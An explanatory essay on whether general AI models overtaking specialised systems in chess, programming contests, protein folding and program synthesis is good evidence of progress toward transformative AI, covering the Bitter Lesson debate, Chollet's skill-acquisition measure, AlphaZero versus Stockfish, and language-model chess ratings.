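# Specialised AI Systems versus General Models as Evidence about AI Progress

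## What is being compared and why forecasters care

Developers can make a computer good at a hard task by building a system for that task alone, or by training one large model on a wide range of material and giving it the task along with thousands of others. Both kinds of system have taken the same public tests in board games, programming contests, theorem proving, abstract puzzles and protein folding, some of them for years. The specialised systems led at first in nearly every case. General models have since overtaken some of them, and AI forecasters treat this as evidence about how soon AI might change the economy.

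The evidence on whether general models outperform specialised systems is mixed. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's general model o3 scored 395.64 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, when the company ran it on them afterwards. OpenAI had prepared another system, o1-ioi, specially for the contest, and it had scored 213. But in November 2026 a purpose-built system, EnsembleFold, took several first places at CASP17, the latest round of the main international test of protein-structure prediction, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report that relies on the supercomputing centre behind the winning entry. A forecaster who knew only the programming result might expect general models to win in the remaining fields,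 while one who knew only the folding result might expect specialised systems to stay ahead wherever the science is hard. Forecasters need to know what produced each result before they can safely draw either conclusion.

### Solvers, models and methods

A specialised solver is a system built for one task, through hand-written rules, a purpose-built architecture (the layout of a neural network), or task-specific training or search. Examples include the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A general model is a trained model with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that people use for many unrelated tasks. For example, the same o3 model that solved olympiad problems could also draft a letter or explain a tax form.

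A general method, unlike a general model, is a single learning procedure that developers use to train a new model for each task. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same procedure to learn chess, shogi and Go, but each game had its own specialised network, and the chess network could not play Go.

An overtaking is the first time a general model scores higher than the best specialised solver on the same test under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a score from a model that gets ten thousand attempts is not really comparable to a score from a model that gets one.

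### Five places where specialisation enters

The distinction between specialist and generalist systems is less clear than the definitions suggest. OpenAI made o1-ioi by further training a general model, o1, and adding some software. It is therefore more useful to ask where developers did work specific to a task, which they can do in five places.

Someone who knows a task can specialise a program for it by writing rules for what the program should do or prefer, as when a chess programmer decides that a rook is worth five pawns. Developers can also specialise a system through its architecture. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, credit AlphaFold's accuracy to architectural choices and training that its builders directed at a single scientific problem.

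Specialisation through training data is harder to see from outside, since the network may look like any other language model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline in which developers collect contest problems on a large scale, generate synthetic reasoning about them, train the model to imitate that reasoning, and then reward the model for programs that run correctly. The model's specialisation comes from this training, not from hand-written rules about programming.

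The fourth place is search, or more broadly the harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a way to select among answers. A harness can greatly change a model's score without changing its weights. In the same work, the score of a model that its developers describe as general rose from 304 to 502 points on olympiad problems after five rounds in which it was made to refine its earlier attempts.

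Tools are the last factor. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, which are general models set up to write and run programs, on protein-folding tasks. The agents could not use any other neural network. They were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their predictions matched the structure found by experiment. The best agent averaged 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures and 24.1 when it could not, so more than half of its score depended on that access.

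### Training, answering and checking

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaZero learned this way from games against itself. Developers now apply the same idea to language models. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a correct answer earns a reward. Habits such as checking a result become more common because they lead to more correct answers.

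Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A model can use it on one long chain of reasoning or on many separate attempts. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that took the second approach. It generated many candidate programs for each problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn. Using this procedure, gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Forecasters need to know that the result involved both the model and the procedure, though which of them deserves the credit is partly a matter of taste.

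Both reinforcement learning and repeated sampling need a way to tell good answers from bad. A verifier is a program that does this automatically. In mathematics it can be a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows; in programming it is usually a set of test cases. Verifiers supply rewards during training, help a harness choose among attempts, and grade the final entry. Tasks with verifiers are therefore convenient for both training and testing, so public contests probably over-represent the kind of work that AI learns fastest.

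Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it appears to have worked out. Developers can partly address this. For its tests on the contest website CodeForces, OpenAI used only contests held after the model's training data ended and searched the training set for matches to the test problems. Such checks depend on the developer's own account of its data.

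A blind test removes most of the worry that a system has already seen the answers, because they are not public when teams enter. In CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), the organisers release the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine or have not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge. An old set of problems with published solutions does not offer comparable protection, even if a company searches its training data carefully.

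### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for expecting general approaches to win comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew it from seventy years of AI research. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so that over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available.
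2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a domain into their systems, and this always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run the gains from built-in knowledge level off. The knowledge can even hold back progress, because it complicates a system in ways that make added computation harder to use.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, and the breakthroughs eventually come from them.
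5. Therefore general methods that make use of computation are in the end the most effective, by a large margin.

Sutton's evidence comes from the history of four fields. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, with self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. These cases are striking, but there are only four, and Sutton chose them. His argument generalises from them, so a field in which built-in knowledge kept its lead would count against it.

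The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the human contribution had not gone away. Image-recognition networks succeeded with convolution, a design people chose so that the network would recognise an object wherever it appeared in the frame. People also produce the training sets. Brooks cites a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no person makes, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in a stage that handles colour, or they could collect and label enough images for the network to learn it. Brooks regards the second option as just as much a way of building knowledge in, and calls the claim that it is not "sleight of hand". He argues that a solution should be measured by everything it required, including human ingenuity at every stage.

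Sutton wrote before Brooks and so was not answering him, but his essay suggests a reply. Sutton grants that modern vision networks rely on convolution and certain invariances. He advises building in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture the complexity of the world, and leaving the finding to them. Convolution fits that definition fairly well, because it contains no description of a stop sign and the same operation works for faces and tumours. The reply therefore has some force on architecture, but less on data. A team that curates thousands of contest problems has put domain work into its model, and cheaper computation does not by itself replace that work.

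Sutton's Bitter Lesson is also narrower than people sometimes suppose. It is about general methods, and a general method such as AlphaZero can produce specialists. It doesn't imply that one set of weights for many tasks will beat a network trained by the same method on a single task. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish domain knowledge from domain specialisation. They accept that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that folds them, but they expect such a system to keep benefiting from a focus on proteins. A forecaster could hold both beliefs without being surprised by the results from programming or protein folding.

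### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gives a different reason for caution in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. It is relative to a scope of tasks, the knowledge the system starts with, the experience it gets, and how far the new tasks differ from anything it has met. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. By Chollet's measure, the first player is far more intelligent.

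Skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it through the specialisation described above. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle competitions based on Chollet's principles, argues that unlimited priors or training data let developers raise a system's skill as high as they like, and that this hides how well the system generalises on its own. Developers supply priors through rules and architecture, and experience through training data. A high score on a familiar kind of task is therefore compatible with almost any level of efficiency.

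A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This weaker claim is enough for forecasters, who need to know whether a system that has mastered one task will require as much data and engineering to master the next.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that even human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution adapted people to a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook other tasks because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is superb by human standards but weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that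 a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization* is well supported on that point, but less so when it invokes the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. The theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern worth learning. The tasks that people pay for have a lot in common, including language and arithmetic, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of them one model could do well. In any case, the paper's view of measurement is close to Chollet's, since it proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks.

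### The forecaster's question

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether that effect comes from one general model or ten thousand specialised solvers. Forecasters of transformative AI are therefore interested in the work AI can automate. This may well not be a measure of intelligence, which is why ARC Prize objects to definitions of artificial general intelligence based on automating most economically valuable work.

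Forecasters want to know whether a win on one test predicts progress on the tasks that would transform the economy. Most of those tasks, such as settling insurance claims or commissioning factories, have no leaderboard. If a general model overtook a specialist because it had become better at many kinds of reasoning, the win is some evidence of progress on these tasks too, even though its developers never had them in mind. If the model won because developers worked on that one domain, the win is mainly evidence about how much it costs to bring a domain up to standard and how many domains would need the same work. If that cost is low enough, AI could still transform the economy, though by a different route and probably on a different timetable.

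A rise in general capability therefore has to compete with other explanations of an overtaking:

- The developers trained the general model so heavily on the domain of the test that it became a specialist there in all but name.
- The general model had more computation than its rival, either in training or while answering.
- The harness did much of the work, by splitting up the problem, retrying, or choosing among attempts.
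- The model borrowed tools, such as a database or even the specialised solver itself.
- Contamination gave the model answers that it would not otherwise have found.
- The opponent was weak, because work on the specialised solver had stopped or because the best one never entered.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and they do not always rule out the first. For example, reinforcement learning on contest problems is both domain training and extra computation, and it may also make a model better at tasks unrelated to contests.

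## Games: AlphaZero, Stockfish and language models

Computers have competed at chess for decades under public rules, so chess is a well-documented case of one kind of system overtaking another. In 1997, programs with hand-written chess knowledge overtook people. The lead then went to a neural network trained by self-play, and later returned to a hand-engineered program, whose developers soon added a small neural network. All these systems were specialised solvers. General language models also play chess now, and the best of them are about as good as a strong club player. A free program on a laptop would beat them almost every time.

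Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points means about 64% of the points, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players, so a rating from a website is not comparable with one from a computer championship.

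### Deep Blue and early Stockfish

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish, an open-source program first released in 2008, chose their moves in much the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method used in the 2016 version of Stockfish. An evaluation function scored each position, and a search looked ahead for the move that led to the best score if both sides played well.

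The evaluation function turned a position into a list of features that chess experts considered important, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature had a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the score was the weighted sum of the features. For example, an extra pawn might add 1.0 to White's score and an exposed king might subtract 0.6, for a total of 0.4.

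A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching eight moves ahead (four for each side) means more than two trillion lines of play. Alpha-beta search skips most of them without changing the result. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level for White, and then finds that another move lets Black win a knight. It can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because White already has a better option. If the program happens to examine the best move first every time, it needs to search only about three million lines.

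Stockfish's developers added many other shortcuts that rely on chess knowledge. The evaluation is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the program plays out captures before it scores a position. The program also tests what would happen if a player passed. Passing is nearly always worse than moving, so if the player still has a very good position after a pass, the program can stop searching that line. This rule fails in certain endgames where any move does harm, so Stockfish switches it off there. Silver and colleagues remark that such programs cannot transfer to other problems without significant human effort, which seems right, since very little of this would help with poker.

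### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced the hand-written evaluation with a neural network and alpha-beta with a different search. The network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and a value v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training goes as follows:

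1. The network starts with random weights. The program has the rules of chess but no openings, piece values or human games.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs many simulations, each of which follows a path through the tree of possible continuations. At each position the simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q + c·p·√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value that the search has found after that move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has neglected.
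3. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages for the moves that led there.
4. After the simulations, good moves have more visits than bad ones. The program turns the visit counts into a set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from them.
5. At the end of the game the program records the result, z, as −1, 0 or +1.
6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. This moves the network's value towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those of the search.
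7. The program uses the new weights for its next games.

The method works because the network plays better with search than without it. The network therefore always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and when it improves, so does the search. Game results correct the network's mistakes, since a wrong evaluation of a position eventually leads to lost games.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one chip. The full run had 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions in each, or about 2.9 billion positions. A person looking at one position per second without stopping would need about ninety years to see that many.

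### The matches against Stockfish

In the 2017 match of 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It scored 64% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine.

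Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions. Both programs had one minute for every move, although Stockfish's developers had worked on deciding when it should search for longer. Its memory for storing analysed positions was one gigabyte, too small for so many threads. The version was also a year old. Other critics pointed to the hardware. There is no neutral way to match the hardware, because TPUs are built for the arithmetic that neural networks need and Stockfish could not have used them.

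DeepMind answered most of these complaints in 2018 with a match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo. The first match therefore probably exaggerated AlphaZero's margin, as critics had said, but fairer conditions did not reverse the result. Part of the drop in the margin may come from the longer thinking time, since stronger play produces more draws and draws reduce rating differences.

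DeepMind did not release AlphaZero or enter it in open tournaments. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's published method, and used it to test the approach against rival programs whose developers could respond.

### Stockfish regains the lead

The main test was the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in which programs play through several leagues on the organisers' hardware and the top two meet in a 100-game final. Stockfish beat Leela by a single point, 50.5 to 49.5, in the Season 14 final in early 2019. Leela beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the next season's final, becoming the first program of its kind to win the championship. It failed to reach the Season 16 final, then beat Stockfish again in April 2020.

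Stockfish beat Leela before adopting the neural network that people often credit with putting it back in the lead. It won the Season 18 final, which ended on 3 July 2020, by 53.5 to 46.5. Its developers added the network, known as NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), in August. Stockfish was therefore about level with Leela when it used its hand-written evaluation, and the network probably kept it ahead afterwards. The version with NNUE won about ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version.

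NNUE came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. The network's first layer takes in which piece stands on which square. Because a chess move changes very little on the board, the program can update this layer by subtracting the contribution of the piece's old square and adding that of the new one, instead of recalculating the whole layer. The rest of the network is small, so an ordinary processor can run it millions of times a second, and Stockfish can keep its deep alpha-beta search. Leela's network is much larger and evaluates each position more accurately, but it needs graphics chips and gets through far fewer positions.

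Stockfish has won every TCEC season since. It beat Leela 58.5 to 41.5 in Season 23 and by only 52 to 48 in Season 25. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports a score of 57.5 out of 100 against Leela in Season 28, a lead of about 50 Elo. In 2026 Stockfish beat a relative newcomer, Reckless, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The final score was 59 to 41, according to a participant in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a computer-chess forum thread. The same participant points out that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in that season's top league, but another replies that the league has too few games to count.

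Stockfish's developers removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in July 2023. That change fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson, since learning replaced chess knowledge that experts had refined for decades. But the search still contains many hand-designed shortcuts, and the process for improving the engine is highly specialised. Volunteers donate computer time to test each proposed change over tens of thousands of games, and the developers keep only the changes that pass a statistical test. By November 2026 the volunteers' computers had played more than 10 billion games. A forecaster who concluded from AlphaZero that large self-taught networks had permanently overtaken engineered programs would have been wrong within three years, because the engineered programs adopted learned evaluation too.

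### One method, many specialists

AlphaZero's results in shogi and Go were more important than its result in chess. DeepMind trained the shogi and Go players with the same algorithm and nearly the same settings as the chess player. The shogi player won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight. The Go player beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40. The developers scaled one setting, the amount of random exploration, to the number of legal moves in each game. They also encoded each game's board and moves from its rules.

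Each game still needed its own network, so AlphaZero is a general method rather than a general model. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes the result as a form of general learning limited to three games.

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out what position each move leads to. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, removed this requirement. It learns to predict the consequences of its moves that matter for choosing well, and searches using those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned dozens of Atari video games without being given their rules. Like AlphaZero, it had to be trained separately for each game.

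AlphaZero and Stockfish both need a very large amount of practice and a clear score at the end, which board games easily provide. A company that wants an AI system to settle insurance claims or manage a building site cannot run the job a million times and score each attempt. AlphaZero showed that a task with a fast simulator and a definite result may need little human expertise to master, and forecasters should have revised their expectations accordingly. How much this matters for the economy depends on how many valuable tasks have those features or could acquire them, which cannot be learned from a chess match.

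### Language models at the board

In August 2025 Google's data-science platform Kaggle and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, where general models play games against each other. Eight language models entered its first chess tournament. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (PedroPinhata, 2025) reports that all four first-round matches ended 4–0. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final (BBC, *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*).

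A knockout with a few games per match is a poor measure of strength. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised a separate ranking in which every pair of models would meet more than a hundred times. The first published list used fewer, with more than 40 matches per pair according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. It rated o3 at about 1686 and Grok 4 at about 1395, roughly the range of casual club players. The models had only text to work from and could not use tools. The tool restriction matters because a model that could run Stockfish would have played Stockfish's moves.

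Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess ranking by February 2026, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says that language models rely on pattern recognition and something like intuition, as people do, and cites the models' written reasoning about pawn structure and king safety. That reasoning is fairly thin evidence, because a model can write familiar chess phrases without using them to choose its move. The improvement over the previous Gemini generation is better supported, because it shows in results. But Game Arena ranks language models only against each other, so a model can top the ranking without getting any closer to Stockfish's playing strength.

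### How strong they are now

A hobbyist's benchmark, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, has more recent figures. It plays language models against each other and against chess programs with known ratings on the website Lichess. The table gives some of its ratings as of late 2026. The reasoning setting, in brackets, controls how much the model reasons before each move.

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first try |
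|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
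| GPT-5.1 (high) | Nov 2025 | 1430 | 1277–1582 | 39 | 99.7% |
| Random mover | – | 400 (fixed) | – | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% |

The intervals are wide because games cost money and most models have played few of them. The top ratings may also be too high. The strongest program in the pool is Eubos, a modest engine rated 2357 and much weaker than Stockfish. It has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2243 should score about a third of the points against it, though many of Eubos's games may have been against weaker models.

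Language models still attempt illegal moves, but now only rarely. In chessbenchllm, each model receives the position and the moves so far, gets one retry after an illegal move, and loses the game after a second. If the risk is the same on every move, a model with a legal rate of 99.5% would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of 40-move games, and a model with a rate of 98.2% would do so in about 52%. GPT-4, from 2023, had a legal rate of only 86.9%. Conventional chess programs never attempt illegal moves, because they generate their candidate moves from the rules.

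Some failures may have little to do with chess. *LLM Chess* (2025) has models choose actions in a conversation, and by design it measures how well they follow instructions as well as how well they play. A model that finds the right move but sends it in the wrong format can lose the game.

Thinking time makes a large difference. GPT-5.1 is rated 1430 at its high reasoning setting and 487 with reasoning switched off. Most of its playing strength therefore comes from test-time compute, which suggests that it works out its moves to a considerable extent rather than just recalling them. But extra thinking did not help every model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower at its highest setting than at the one below, although the difference is within the margin of error.

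Contamination is a smaller worry in chess than in many tests, since most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) addresses the remaining risk with 100 new engine-generated puzzles, each with a single best move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. Five human players tried samples of about 20 puzzles. The two highest scorers, rated 2400 and 2035, both got 75%, while a player rated 2265 got 50%. The human scores are only approximate because the samples were small, but strong players did much better than the models of that time.

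### The distance from Stockfish

Stockfish's rating on the main computer lists is about 3650, but this can't be compared directly with 2243 because the two ratings come from different pools. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) provides a better comparison, with all ratings on one scale. It reports games between several language models and versions of Stockfish with a strict limit on how many positions they could examine before each move.

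Stockfish was rated 2085 when limited to 100 positions, 2597 with 1,000, and 2838 with 3,000. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. A leading general model of mid-2026 was therefore about as strong as Stockfish limited to 100 positions. The 2016 version of Stockfish, on the hardware DeepMind gave it, examined 70 million positions per second, so 100 would have taken it less than two millionths of a second. Today's version is slower per position because of its neural network, but the comparison would not be very different.

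Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how often each model made a mistake, defined as a move that reduced the expected result by at least ten percentage points according to Stockfish. On 1,000 positions from ordinary human games, GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice was a mistake 13% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11%. At those rates, a model would make four or five mistakes in 40 moves, and any of them could decide a game against an opponent that makes almost none.

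The same model can get very different ratings from different testers. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071 here but 1587 on chessbenchllm. Bhaskar and colleagues started their games from two standard openings, played only 32 games per model and anchored their scale differently. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes to the gap. Its size is a reason for caution about a rise of one or two hundred points between model versions when different people measured them.

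The main purpose of the paper was to build a better chess player out of a language model. The resulting system, Queen, combines a small general language model with a chess network from the Leela project, using extra layers that let the language model draw on what the chess network has computed about the position. Queen has about four billion weights, roughly a thousandth of the number the paper attributes to the leading general models. Its rating of 2697 is close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess.

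Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much the chess network contributed by comparing an early version of the system, rated 1782, with one whose language model was trained on a written list of the pieces and their squares instead of the network's output. The second version was rated 514, the same rating they gave a model that lost all 32 of its games. A version that kept the chess network but was not first taught to read its output did equally badly. The remaining gains came from seven rounds in which the system analysed positions, Stockfish filtered out the errors, and the system learned from the analyses that passed.

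Queen is therefore specialised in its architecture, its training data and the program that checks the answers. It can converse, but it plays less well than the chess network inside it. Its explanations are also less accurate than those of the large general models, according to a GPT-5.6 Sol grader, which gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave itself 3.61. The general models discuss chess better than Queen but play it worse, which is roughly what one would expect from their training.

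### Poker, Diplomacy and NetHack

Specialised solvers have also done well at games that, unlike chess, hide information from the players. In 2019 Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. It learned a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself and refined that strategy by search during each hand. In 2022 Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and may betray each other. Cicero combined a language model trained on Diplomacy conversations with a separate planning component that chose its moves and set the goals for the language model's messages.

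A match between one of these systems and a current general model would be a useful test, but Game Arena does not provide one. Its poker tournament, which began in February 2026, used the two-player form of the game and included only language models. Its other new game, Werewolf, in which a group tries to identify hidden enemies through discussion, is closer to Diplomacy, but again the models play each other. Kelly reports that the two Gemini 3 models led in both Werewolf and chess. Because the games require different skills, this is modest evidence of a shared ability, though it rests on two models from one company.

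Hand-written bots beat trained neural networks at the 2021 NetHack Challenge, which complicates the idea that learning always overtakes hand-written rules. NetHack is a computer game from the 1980s in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time, collects hundreds of kinds of object and often dies from something unforeseen. A good game lasts tens of thousands of turns. The best bot, AutoAscend, followed explicit rules about when to fight, eat, pray and retreat. No entry came close to finishing the game.

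This happened four years after AlphaZero, so the general method had not mastered games in order of difficulty. NetHack has a score and a simulator, but success depends on long chains of actions whose benefit appears much later, and on facts that a beginner would take a long time to discover by accident. Players learn many of these facts from written guides. A language model may have been trained on the same guides, which could give it an advantage over the networks of 2021. That advantage would come from knowledge of one game, so a forecaster would have to separate it from better planning.

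### What chess can tell a forecaster

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Many people had expected that a machine able to win such a match would need something like human thought, and would therefore be able to do much else. Simpler methods specific to chess turned out to be enough, and twenty more years of progress in chess programs made no direct difference to how well computers could read a contract or diagnose an illness. Someone who raised their forecast of transformative AI each time the best chess rating went up would have been misled for two decades.

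AlphaZero deserved a larger update because the same procedure worked on several games, but that update should have been about tasks where a system can practise quickly and receive a clear score. Stockfish's recovery shows that a specialist can retake the lead by borrowing from the general method that overtook it.

Poor chess also doesn't show that language models lack generality, since humans are general and cannot beat Stockfish either. Chess ratings follow general ability only loosely. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that answers without extended reasoning, is rated higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in chessbenchllm's list, probably because its training text included many recorded games. GPT-5.5 is far more useful than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct for almost any other work, but plays at about the level of random moves. Within a year, the chess ratings of OpenAI's models fell from 1430 to 378 and then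 rose to 1996, while their competence at programming and writing did not change in that way. A better model can score a thousand points lower, so chess ratings do not measure what a forecaster wants to know.

The part of the chess results that bears on the economy concerns reliability more than skill. Even if 99.5% of moves are legal, a 200-step process with the same error rate at each step would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Many jobs consist of long sequences in which every step has to obey rules. The remedy is often simple, because software can check the rules and reject an illegal step, as chess programs have always done. Forecasters therefore need to ask how much of the work has such a check.

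Epoch AI calls the broader significance of chess low, but it thinks its chess puzzles plausibly measure important aspects of reasoning, such as planning. It also values the puzzles because they are cheap to run and leading models were far from solving them all. Forecasters can learn more from games that the model has never seen, where the number of attempts it needs is part of the score. The game-like tasks of ARC-AGI-3 follow that design. A general model that quickly learned a long series of unfamiliar games would show the efficiency that Chollet describes, even if it lost to a specialised solver at every one.

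## Program synthesis and programming contests

Computer scientists have wanted programs that write other programs since at least the 1950s, when the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem formally. They now test such programs in two settings. Formal synthesis asks for a program that provably meets a set of conditions written in logic. In programming contests, the task is described in about a page of English, and the organisers run each entry on hidden test cases. General models have roughly caught up with specialised solvers on several kinds of formal synthesis but trail far behind on one. In contests, they have overtaken both specialised systems and the best human competitors.

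### Synthesis from a logical specification

Researchers often state formal synthesis problems in a standard form called syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS. A SyGuS problem consists of a background theory such as integer arithmetic, an unknown function f, a logical formula φ that f must satisfy, and a grammar that defines the expressions a solver may use. A solution is an expression from the grammar that, when used as f, makes φ true for every input.

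Suppose f takes two integers, x and y, and φ requires that

- f(x, y) ≥ x and f(x, y) ≥ y, and
- f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y.

The only function that fits is the larger of the two numbers. Let the grammar allow x, y, the sum of two expressions, and "if a ≥ b then c else d". An enumerative solver tries expressions from the shortest upwards, with help from a verifier that looks for inputs on which a candidate fails:

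1. The solver proposes x. The verifier finds that this fails when x = 0 and y = 1, because the result is smaller than y. The solver stores that input.
2. The expression y is correct on the stored input, so the solver proposes it. The verifier finds that it fails when x = 1 and y = 0.
3. The next expression that is correct on both stored inputs is x + y. It fails when both numbers are 1, because the result, 2, equals neither of them.
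4. Every longer sum fails on at least one of the three stored inputs. The next expression to pass them all is "if x ≥ y then x else y". The verifier proves that no counterexample exists, and the solver returns it.

This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Running a candidate on a few stored inputs is much faster than proving it correct, so the solver attempts a proof only for candidates that pass them all. The difficulty is the number of candidates. In this grammar, 38 expressions are no longer than the answer. If the task is instead to find the largest of three numbers, which adds a third variable, there are about 54 million. Practical solvers skip many of these, for instance by not trying y + x after x + y, but plain enumeration is still too slow to find long programs.

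### Language models against the solvers

Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024), in *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with cvc5, a leading SyGuS solver, on 609 problems from the SyGuS competition. GPT-3.5 solved 303 problems, with up to six attempts at each, and cvc5 solved 415.

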